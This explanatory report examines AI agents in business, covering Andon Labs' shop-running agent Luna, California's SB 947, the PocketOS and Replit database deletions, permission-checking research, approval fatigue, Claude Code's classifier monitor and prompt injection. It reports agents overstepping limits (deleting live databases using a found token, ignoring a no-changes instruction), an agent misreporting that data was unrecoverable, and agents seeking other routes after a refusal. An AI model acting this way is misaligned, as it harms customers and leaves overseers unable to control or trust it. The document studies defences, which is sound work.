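Press reports of the shop's losses differ mainly because they refer to different dates. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* put them at $13,000 in April. By August the shop's bank balance had fallen by $38,814, from $100,000 to $61,186, according to figures from *Time* magazine in The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*. Together, the reports imply that the shop lost roughly $7,000 a month between late April and mid-August. But the balance is a poor measure of profit because it leaves out the value of unsold stock and any bills Andon Labs paid from other accounts. The rent alone is $7,500 a month, so either sales covered the other costs or Andon Labs paid some of them separately.

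Luna's hiring created risks that the balance doesn't show. It advertised on the job site Indeed and held about 20 interviews of five to 15 minutes each, with its camera off. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. SUCCESS (2026), a business magazine, reported in April that Luna had set the pay of the women it hired $2 an hour below the man's. California's equal-pay law doesn't require proof that an employer meant to discriminate. If the jobs were substantially similar, the employer would have to justify the gap by a factor such as experience.

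Andon Labs signed the lease and formally employs everyone in the shop, with guaranteed pay. When Luna cancels a shift, people at the company arrange the workers' pay, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. The post on the shop's website claims that if the store fails, "it's my failure", meaning Luna's, but the landlord can't collect rent from Luna.

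Andon Labs presents its role as temporary. In its launch statement, as reported by blooloop, a trade publication for visitor attractions, it promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", then added "For now" and predicted that people would eventually be unable to stay in the loop. This confuses reviewing an agent's decisions with being responsible for them. A company that stopped reviewing its agent's decisions would still be the employer, and would have to answer for decisions that nobody there had read.

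### Who dismissed the late employee

One of the shop's workers arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and lost the job in July 2026. Andon Labs announced this on 14 August as the first known case of an AI boss firing a human. Its post, which Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes at length, describes a more complicated sequence of events.

Luna had written a staff handbook after Andon Labs asked whether the shop had any basic rules. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness could lead to reduced hours or dismissal. The handbook then "disappeared" from Luna's memory, presumably because the harness no longer included it in the text it sent to the model. Luna excused every late arrival. When the worker said they would start at 10:45, Luna replied that the first hour was quiet anyway, and the worker clocked in at 11:08.

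A few lines of ordinary code could have counted the late arrivals. Only six of the 23 shifts started on time, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. But the handbook counted only unexcused lateness, and Luna kept excusing it, so the rule might not have applied even if Luna had remembered it.

Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and recommended a documented verbal warning, because the file contained no earlier formal step. The Next Web's report that Luna had been issuing warnings for months seems to be wrong. An Andon Labs employee then told Luna that several conversations about the lateness had already taken place offline, and asked it to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Luna then recommended dismissal. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, acknowledged to *Time* that the employee had asked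 "a leading question". People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had suggested giving the worker the news in a conversation, which in practice meant that a human would do it, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026).

The employer had already formed a view when it asked its software a leading question and acted on the answer, so the episode is weak evidence that Luna can decide to fire anyone. The evidence against the worker was strong, and Petersson says a human manager would have acted much sooner.

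Andon Labs also replayed the scenario on seven leading models. The most capable ones reached the same verdict and weaker ones hesitated more, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). If the replays included the leading question, they mainly tested whether a model would follow a strong hint from its operator. It would be more informative to give each model the attendance records with no hint and see whether it raised the problem.

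Luna's ordinary conduct suggests that it might not. In another incident that July, an employee warned of a half-hour delay but opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, by then running on a newer model, logged "no issue". According to the newsletter LobsterBlog, the agents running Andon Market and Andon Labs' café in Stockholm forgave all 27 late arrivals and approved every request for time off, including seven at short notice that left the store closed. Claudius had been similarly lenient with discounts, and Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them too accommodating in business.

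That leniency may not last. Petersson warns that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and a shop's owner has little say in how the next model will treat staff. Luna was less cautious about filling the vacancy. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna recommended a possibly underqualified candidate who had missed the first interview.

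### California's law on automated dismissals

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, California's "No Robo Bosses Act", which prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The law defines such systems to include software that issues a score, a classification or a recommendation, so it would very likely cover Luna. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, although *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, from the same publication, gives 1 January.

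An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output has further duties. A person must corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the dismissed worker in writing that it relied primarily on such a system, that a person corroborated the result, and whom to contact about it. On request, the employer must describe the data about the worker that the system used.

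One of the law-firm summaries gives an example similar to the Andon case. Software reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence, but the personnel file shows that the employee was on protected leave. The employer then can't dismiss the employee on the basis of the flag. The timecards may be accurate, and the reviewer catches the mistake only by checking the personnel file, which the software didn't have, so a second model reading the same timecards would probably miss it too.

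Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025. In his veto letter, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" even for innocuous tools (Elletson 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill would have covered hiring, pay and promotion as well as dismissal, and independent contractors as well as employees, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The new act's human-review duties don't cover hiring or pay, so they wouldn't apply to Luna's five-minute interviews or the wages it set. The act does bar employers from using AI systems to violate existing employment law, which could matter for the pay gap. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* reports that the state's labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the act.

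SB 947 would probably not have stopped the dismissal at Andon Market. People reviewed the recommendation, so Andon Labs did not rely solely on Luna. It is less clear whether it relied "primarily" on Luna, because the statute doesn't define the word. Andon Labs could argue that its staff had already decided, in which case the duties to corroborate and notify might not apply. If the duties did apply, the attendance records would have made corroboration easy.

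The law is better suited to an employer whose software produces hundreds of recommendations a month and whose managers sign them unread. Those managers would have to look at the evidence, and a court could ask what they had looked at. How much this protects workers will depend on whether employers give reviewers enough time to disagree, which is also a problem with approval prompts. The law does less about a manager who has already chosen whom to dismiss and keeps asking the software until it recommends that person.

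## The PocketOS database deletion

In April 2026 a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder, Jer Crane, whereas the staff of Andon Labs had days to disagree with Luna about the dismissal.

Three other companies supplied parts of the system. Cursor made the code editor and its built-in agent, Anthropic trained the model the agent used (Claude Opus 4.6), and Railway hosted the database.

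### From a credential mismatch to a missing database

Most of the known details come from Crane's long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them, when it encountered a mismatched credential. According to Crane, it decided on its own to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk where Railway keeps a database's files.

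To do that, it needed a credential for Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to the task, a token Crane had created for adding and removing web domains. The agent then sent Railway's API a single request, `volumeDelete`, which deleted the volume holding the live customer data, along with the volume's backups. The latest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, although reports disagree on the date. Crane, posting on Saturday 25 April, placed it on Friday afternoon and described 23 April as the day before. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, also give 24 April. One news article in the database gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. In an ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib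 (2026) calls Sunday the day after the incident, probably counting from Crane's post.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up within the past three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Neither these businesses nor the people waiting for their cars had any say in PocketOS's choice of Cursor or Railway.

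### The missing controls

Programmers had standard ways of preventing every step of this long before language models existed. The most obvious is a narrower credential. Crane wanted the token only for domains, but it worked on everything in his account. He claims that Railway offered nothing narrower. Abdelwahab disputes this in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He lists tokens limited to a single workspace, project, or environment within a project, but concedes that Railway's website didn't make it obvious which to pick and steered people towards more access than they needed.

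This only partly answers Crane. A program that manages the domains of a live service presumably needs a token for the live project. The narrower tokens limit where a program can act, and Abdelwahab mentions no limit on what it can do there. So even the narrowest suitable token could apparently have deleted the live volume. Crane needed a token that could change domains and do nothing else. Failing that, he could have kept the broad one in a password store that the agent couldn't read. (Some research systems narrow an agent's authority automatically for each task.)

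PocketOS also needed a firmer separation between its test and live systems. Neither Crane nor Railway explains how a job in staging reached the live volume, although Abdelwahab suggests that the API treats the two environments alike. If PocketOS had kept staging in a separate Railway account, filled it with invented customers, and kept live tokens out of the agent's reach, the same command could have destroyed only test data.

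Nobody had to confirm the deletion either. Cursor's harness could have paused before running the command, and Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop such commands. He doesn't say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask for approval, which matters a great deal for judging Cursor. Someone watching the agent would probably not have had time to stop it. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes another case, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

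Crane also thinks Railway's API should have required a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the account's owner. Some programmers found the idea of confirmation odd, because an API exists so that programs can make requests with nobody at the keyboard. Their objection holds against requiring someone to type "DELETE", since an agent can do that too, but not against the kind of confirmation Crane proposed.

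Delayed deletion is simpler because nobody has to spot the mistake in advance. The host disconnects the volume at once but erases it only after a set period, during which the owner can reverse the request. A live database going offline is hard to miss, so the owner would very likely notice in time. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately.

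Railway had documented this difference between API and website deletions. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee quoted the documentation and explained that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. Railway therefore knew about the gap and could have closed it earlier.

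The last missing control was a backup stored elsewhere. Crane complains, quoting Railway's documentation, that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume. A backup protects against a mistake only if the same mistake can't destroy it. PocketOS could have copied its database every night to another company's storage, using a credential that could add copies but not delete them. It would have lost at most a day of bookings, even if Railway had recovered nothing.

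### The recovery and Railway's changes

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. According to Crane, Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

It did so that weekend. Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday 26 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the announcement with Monday's date, probably because of a difference in time zones. Crane and Cooper both say the restoration took 30 minutes from the time Cooper stepped in. PocketOS therefore seems to have spent most of the two days waiting for someone who could start the repair.

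Railway says that PocketOS got all its data back. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site in case a data centre fails. He also writes that the deletion had made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" on the website, which seems to conflict with the documentation that Crane quotes. He doesn't say which copies Railway used. Either way, a recent copy had survived, but Crane could neither see it nor restore it himself, and PocketOS couldn't have planned around a backup it learned of only when Railway's chief executive intervened.

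Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that API deletions would have the same 48-hour delay as deletions on the website. Railway now also delays deleting backups, and Abdelwahab promises to make the reach of each token clearer. He doesn't promise tokens limited to particular operations, which Crane had asked for.

Abdelwahab also recommends that agents use Railway's own tools, which come with short-lived credentials and let the customer choose which projects an agent can reach. He claims that this makes it impossible "for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because PocketOS's agent reached Railway through an ordinary command line and a token it had found, and better official tools would not have stopped it.

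The 48-hour delay also covers only the deletion of a whole volume, so an agent with a database password can still erase every record without deleting the volume. In July 2026 the Russian site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5, a newer and stronger model, had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups recovered only part of the data.

### Who was to blame

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left Anthropic's responsibility for a later post. He complained that the model produced a destructive command the user hadn't requested, even though Cursor's built-in instructions prohibited such commands and PocketOS had added its own safety rules. He concludes that instructions to a model are only advisory and that the limits have to be in the API and the tokens. This distinction between instructions and permissions somewhat weakens his own position, because PocketOS had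 also relied on instructions.

Crane also cites an earlier case that may reflect worse on Cursor. In December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee admitted to a critical bug in the enforcement of its planning mode, which was supposed to prevent changes until the user approved them. If Crane's summary is right, Cursor's own code failed, which is a clearer fault in the product than a model failing to follow an instruction.

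Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called a "legacy endpoint", meaning an old part of the API. With the first phrase, Cooper treats the agent as PocketOS's responsibility, which is fair because PocketOS chose and ran it. "Legacy" is less convincing, since Railway's documentation described the operation and Abdelwahab acknowledges that customers' automated scripts have long relied on the API carrying out requests immediately.

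Other people mainly blamed PocketOS. In sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, another thread on Railway's forum, one reply told customers they should be fine if they didn't leave a live key "in a random file like this guy did". The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blamed the decision to give an agent access to the live system. Crane would probably object that he had given the agent a task in staging. But a program that can read a file can use any password in it, so PocketOS had unintentionally given the agent access to the live system.

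Critics also pointed to the lack of a recent backup outside Railway. Crane says Railway never warned him what the token could do, and that he wouldn't have stored it if he had known. That is a reasonable excuse for storing the token but a poor one for the lack of backups, because the documentation he quotes contains the warning about backups, even if he is right that few customers would have found it.

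ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it reported the recovery.

PocketOS, Cursor and Railway could each have prevented the loss without help from the others. Railway had the strongest reason to act, because one change to its API would protect every customer, including from careless employees and stolen tokens. PocketOS was best placed to keep an independent backup, since only PocketOS knew how much a lost day of bookings would cost its customers. Those customers would ordinarily seek compensation from PocketOS first, because their contracts are with it. PocketOS could then try to recover the money from its suppliers, and Crane had already contacted lawyers, but it is uncertain whether a court would award compensation for lost business data.

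### The agent's written "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent's reply began with "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", which Gizmodo takes to be one of its instructions. The agent then said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had checked nothing, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this "the agent on the record, in writing". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because some came from the chatbot itself.

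The Verge was right to be cautious. The harness sent the model the usual history with Crane's question added, and the model generated a plausible answer from the rules, commands and results in that history. Nothing in this procedure ensures that the answer accurately describes the computation that produced the command. A different model given the same history and asked "Why did you do this?" would probably write a similar confession, even though it hadn't issued the command.

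Researchers at Anthropic found a simple example of such a mismatch in 2025 when they traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the one. Later experiments at Anthropic suggested that models can sometimes report their internal states correctly, but even the best model did so only about a fifth of the time in a test designed to detect this ability.

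Parts of the confession may still be true. Cursor's record of commands would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation, and Crane confirms that the rules the agent quoted match the real ones. The confession adds no evidence on either point. But no list of commands could confirm its claim that the agent "guessed", so the popular explanation of the incident, that the agent wrongly assumed it was deleting something in staging, rests largely on text that the model generated after the fact.

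The wording of a question can also shape the answer. Crane doesn't quote his exact question, but an upset user who asks a model why it destroyed the database is likely to get an apology. Live Science notes that agents can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to produce answers that please the user. Andon Labs had a similar problem when an employee asked Luna a leading question about the late worker.

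Better evidence would start with the full record of commands and any text the model produced before sending the deletion request. That text could also misdescribe the model's computation, but the deletion couldn't have influenced it. An investigator could then restart the agent many times from just before the deletion, changing one thing at a time. Suppose it deleted the volume in 30 of 100 runs with the original rules and in 28 of 100 with the rules removed. The rules would then have made little or no difference, regardless of how the confession described them. Crane published the deletion command and the confession, but not the rest of the record.

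### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Nine months earlier, an agent had deleted another live database and given an incorrect account of the damage, which its user could check. The agent was sold by Replit to build applications, and Replit also hosts those applications and their databases. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was trying out the agent and had told it to make no further changes without his permission. It then ran a command that wiped records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

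The agent wrote that it had "panicked" and that Lemkin couldn't recover the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that Replit still held.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly, called the deletion unacceptable, and offered Lemkin a refund. He also said Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. A separate development database would have protected Lemkin's live data even if the model had again failed to follow his instruction.

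Replit could respond so fully because it supplied the agent, the database and the rollback feature. It had no separate host to blame, and it could fix every step between the model's request and the stored data. Crane relied on Cursor for the agent and Railway for data storage. Railway could delay a deletion but couldn't control which files the agent read, and Cursor could restrict the agent but couldn't change Railway's API.

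Relying on a single supplier makes it easier to know whom to ask for a refund, but it concentrates the risk. If Replit's rollback had failed, Lemkin would have had to rely on Replit having kept another copy. A customer in his position needs an outside backup as much as PocketOS did.

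## Software that checks each action before it runs

A narrower token would have protected PocketOS's database, but a token narrow enough for one task is often too narrow for the next. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A programming agent that connects with one common type of broad token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository (code project) the user can access. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository, and GitHub offers finer tokens that would allow just that. But the user's next task might be to repair a failed build, which requires write access, and the one after that might involve another repository. So many users will probably issue one broad token and leave it in place.

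Permission software can limit what an agent does with a token, without changing the token itself, by checking each tool call before it runs. Surapani and colleagues connect this to complete mediation, an old security principle that requires a check at every attempted access, rather than allowing everything from the start as a broad credential would.

### Where a rule can apply

A rule can narrow an agent's authority at five points, and the table gives one rule for each, using the shop's refund agent. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to handle part of a job.

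| What the rule limits | Rule for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Which tools the model can see | Offer `issue_refund` only in cases that the customer opened as a refund request |
| Whether the call is needed now | Run `issue_refund` only after `look_up_order` has found the order, and only once per item |
| Which arguments are allowed | The amount must equal the price of an item in the order and be no more than $100 |
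| What data comes back | `look_up_order` returns items, prices and delivery status, but no card details or addresses |
| What a sub-agent inherits | A sub-agent that translates emails gets no tools |

The rule on returned data would have protected the friend from the earlier example, since an agent that never receives a home address can't email it to a stranger. The sub-agent rule applies Surapani and colleagues' principle that authority should only shrink as one agent passes it to another. This is easy to get wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) points out that a sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction in place of a user's message, so its actions look as if the user had asked for them. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, and checks the sub-agent's actions again when the results come back.

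*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) tested software that hides tools until the agent needs them. The software works out a sequence of tools that would complete the task and shows the model only the next one. It also withholds risky tools until a trusted step has authorised them, so `send_email` stays hidden until the recipient is confirmed.

The experiment used 182 simulated tasks with 100 tools, and a test agent that obeyed any planted instruction if it could see the tool it needed. With every tool visible, all the attacks worked. With software hiding some of the tools, none worked against the test agent or seven real language models. That result follows almost automatically from the design, because an agent can't call a tool that the harness doesn't offer.

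At the recommended setting, the agent completed every task. When Iyer and Babu lowered the penalty for risky tools, the software planned routes through tools that it then withheld, and half of the tasks that needed authorisation failed. The real models also processed about 17% more text with the risk rules than with the same filter without them. The protection disappears if an attacker can forge the authorisation, for example by sending an email whose text can mark its own recipient as confirmed.

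### Permissions on resources

A rule about one tool can leave an agent able to do the same thing another way. An agent that may not call a calendar's delete function might still delete an event through the calendar's web page. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the things an agent acts on, called resources, and enforces the same permissions on web pages and on the interfaces that programs use.

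Applications arrange their resources in hierarchies. A year in a calendar contains months, which contain days, so permission to read 2026 includes June. Each permission pairs a resource with an action, such as `Year(2026)::Month(June)` with `read`. When the agent makes a call, a function that the application supplies works out from the actual arguments which permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts those the user has granted, and runs the call only if nothing remains:

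```
needed:     read June 2026, read July 2026
granted:    read June 2026
remaining:  read July 2026  ->  refuse
```

On web pages, AC4A covers up the parts that the agent has no permission to see before the page reaches the model.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated the system on a tic-tac-toe game and on a flight booking that involved Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent allowed to read the calendar for June couldn't read July or add an event on 29 June. It needed separate permissions from the user to book a particular flight and to read the credit card to pay for it. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests by hand, so the demonstration shows that the checks work, but not how many attacks they would stop, how many tasks would fail because of them, or how much overhead they would add. The booking required at least four permissions from the user,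 which suggests that much of the overhead would be the user's time.

Somebody also has to write and maintain the translation from calls and page elements to resources, which Sharma and Grossman consider the most significant practical limitation. Page elements that match no rule stay visible, so if a website renames its calendar grid, the agent may see all of it. AC4A can't compare amounts, so the shop would have to model "refunds up to $100" as a separate resource. Permissions last until the user removes them, so an agent allowed to change one event could later use that permission to delete another on the same date.

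### Rules that change during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent's tool calls with rules about tool names and arguments, which can change as the agent gets new information. Ordinary code checks every call against the current rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. Under the same rules, the same call always gets the same result.

In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. A language model writes initial rules that allow only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines that the new rules would allow more than the old ones, so the change needs approval. Once the agent has looked up Alice's Slack name, the model proposes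 allowing Slack messages only to her. Progent applies this change automatically because it narrows the rules. If one of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the rules don't allow `send_email`. Even if the email misleads the model into proposing a rule that allows it, the solver still classifies the change as an expansion, which someone can refuse.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks with planted attacks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. The researchers report that the agents remained about as useful on ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, 6% of the rule changes needed approval. Progent adds work for the language model that writes and updates the rules. An owner can set Progent to automatically approve every expansion of the agent's permissions,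 but this would remove most of the protection.

### Showing the model how powerful a tool is

A model can still choose a needlessly powerful tool within the limits that such systems enforce. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios that measure how often this happens. In one scenario, a user wants to change an employee's manager in the company's records. Three tools make the change through the normal personnel system. Three others also work but are more powerful, for instance by writing directly to the database and skipping its checks. Six of 11 agents chose a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios, and temporary errors in the ordinary tools made this more common.

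Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's proposal, from October 2026, is to show the model what each tool costs in authority. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds that its owner sets. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills slowly. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The price also depends on three properties that are dangerous in combination: text from strangers, private data, and a way to send information out or change things elsewhere. If a session has k of these properties, then, leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests,

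cost per minute = (sum of the weights) / (1 − k/3).

The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. The software refuses the third at any price.

Suppose the agent has to repair a build after reading public issues, which strangers can write. Reading the code costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access brings in a second property and raises the cost to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. In the proposal's example, an agent that starts with read access and borrows write access for six of its 20 minutes is charged 93 units. Requesting both for the full 20 minutes would cost 240. These figures come from a simulation with parameters that the researchers picked for illustration, so they don't show whether real models would respond to the prices.

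Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested a simpler version on eight models. They added a label to each tool in ToolPrivBench, such as "administer, cost 8/10", but didn't enforce any limits. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, though a retry would have worked. The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, which halved the rate for the model with the largest drop. Labels with irrelevant information in the same format didn't help.

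On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until the model had tried each ordinary one once. The best result came from combining labels with an instruction to use the least authority necessary, which raised the share of scenarios that one model completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. In the rest, it still used a powerful tool or failed to finish. The test included no attacks. Labels are cheap to try, since 13,600 runs on hosted models cost about $118, less than a cent each.

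### What people approve

Progent can send difficult decisions to a person, and commercial agents have relied on people far more heavily. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%.

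High approval rates don't prove that people are careless, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a better test. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

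The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose database is at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in promoting a replacement for manual approval. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were equally low throughout. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that agents had submitted to public projects. Over time, the reviewers approved more and scrutinized less, though better code could explain some of the extra approvals.

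Many people also turn off the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic's August post. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that a long run of approvals may reflect only fatigue and pressure to deliver, rather than trust in the agent or a wish for fewer questions.

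### What a prompt should show

Some approval prompts give people little to review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus by default ask users to approve an action without describing it, while Claude Code displays the raw command. A raw command can also be uninformative, since one like `python3 setup.py` looks routine to a programmer but runs whatever the file contains.

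Suppose the refund agent wants to email a spreadsheet. A prompt that reads "Allow `send_email`?" invites a yes. A more useful one would state the external effect:

> This action will send the email "Your refund" to j.meyer@example.com, who is not the customer in this case. The attached file, orders.csv, contains the names and addresses of 2,300 customers. You cannot recall this email.

An employee who knows nothing about programming could refuse that. The recipient and the attachment matter most because they determine who receives what information, and the tool's name shows neither. For a refund, the prompt should show the amount, the item and the customer's complaint side by side. The harness should take these details from the tool call, the order database and the file itself, because a description written by the model could repeat its mistake.

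There is still little evidence that such previews help. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for later studies, that they lead to closer review and better decisions. Even a clear prompt may get little attention if it is the sixtieth of the day, so the shop should save prompts for actions that it can't reverse.

### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic has chosen to ask people to approve actions less often. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode by default, unless the user had already chosen a different setting. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps the following week.

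In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since programmers can review and undo such edits. A second language model, called a classifier, decides whether to allow or block riskier actions such as shell commands and web requests. It checks each of these actions quickly, then reasons more slowly about any it flagged as suspicious. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

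The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic withholds the explanations so the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. Claudius's manager didn't have this protection, and approved most of the lenient treatment Claudius proposed.

In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees' agents. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the August experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the testers. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker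 evidence because users had chosen their own mode and a model graded the harm.

The checks use a few extra tokens per call, which Anthropic no longer charges to subscribers on the affected plans. Auto mode looks like an improvement for people who approve everything or have switched the checks off. Anthropic concedes that it may be worse for someone who reads each command carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

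### Permitted and still wrong

All five rules in the table would have allowed the shop's original mistake, because $89 was the price of an item in the order, the coffee grinder. If a model has to work out from the customer's email which item is broken, a rule about the price is reliable only if the model identifies the item correctly.

Progent has a similar gap. Its example rule allows any message to Alice on Slack, so the agent could send her the wrong summary or someone's medical records.

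Software can also misread what the user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. One user asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Progent's solver can't catch a comparable mistake in the initial rules, because it only checks whether a change to the rules allows more than before. If the model's first set of rules is too broad, the agent can take the extra actions it permits without anyone's approval.

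Stricter rules reduce these errors but block more legitimate work. Under the October proposal, a session that has read both public issues and private code can't publish anything, even if the user wants to move that code into a public project. The owner would have to approve an exception.

After a refusal, the agent may also try another way to achieve the same thing. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* denied several requests, saw the agent continue with a different approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the intended limit. If the shop's software refuses a $130 refund, the agent might email the customer a promise of store credit for the same amount. A rule on the total value of compensation would cover both, provided that the software checks every way the agent can give compensation.

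The shop can send refused refunds to its staff, who can look at the photograph of the kettle and decide. If the rules are so tight that staff receive most cases, the agent saves them little work, and someone will probably loosen the rules.

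## Email assistants that follow instructions hidden in messages

The shop's rules so far guard mainly against a model that makes mistakes. Someone can also cause a wrong tool call on purpose by putting instructions for the agent in an email it will read. The harness adds the email to the same history as the shop's instructions, and the model receives everything as one stream of text. Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from.

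This attack is called prompt injection. Willison helped coin the term in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types part of a database command into a website's form and the site runs it. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models offer no equivalent guarantee, because a model may follow instructions in any text it receives. Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, which makes the attack succeed less often but does not guarantee that it will fail.

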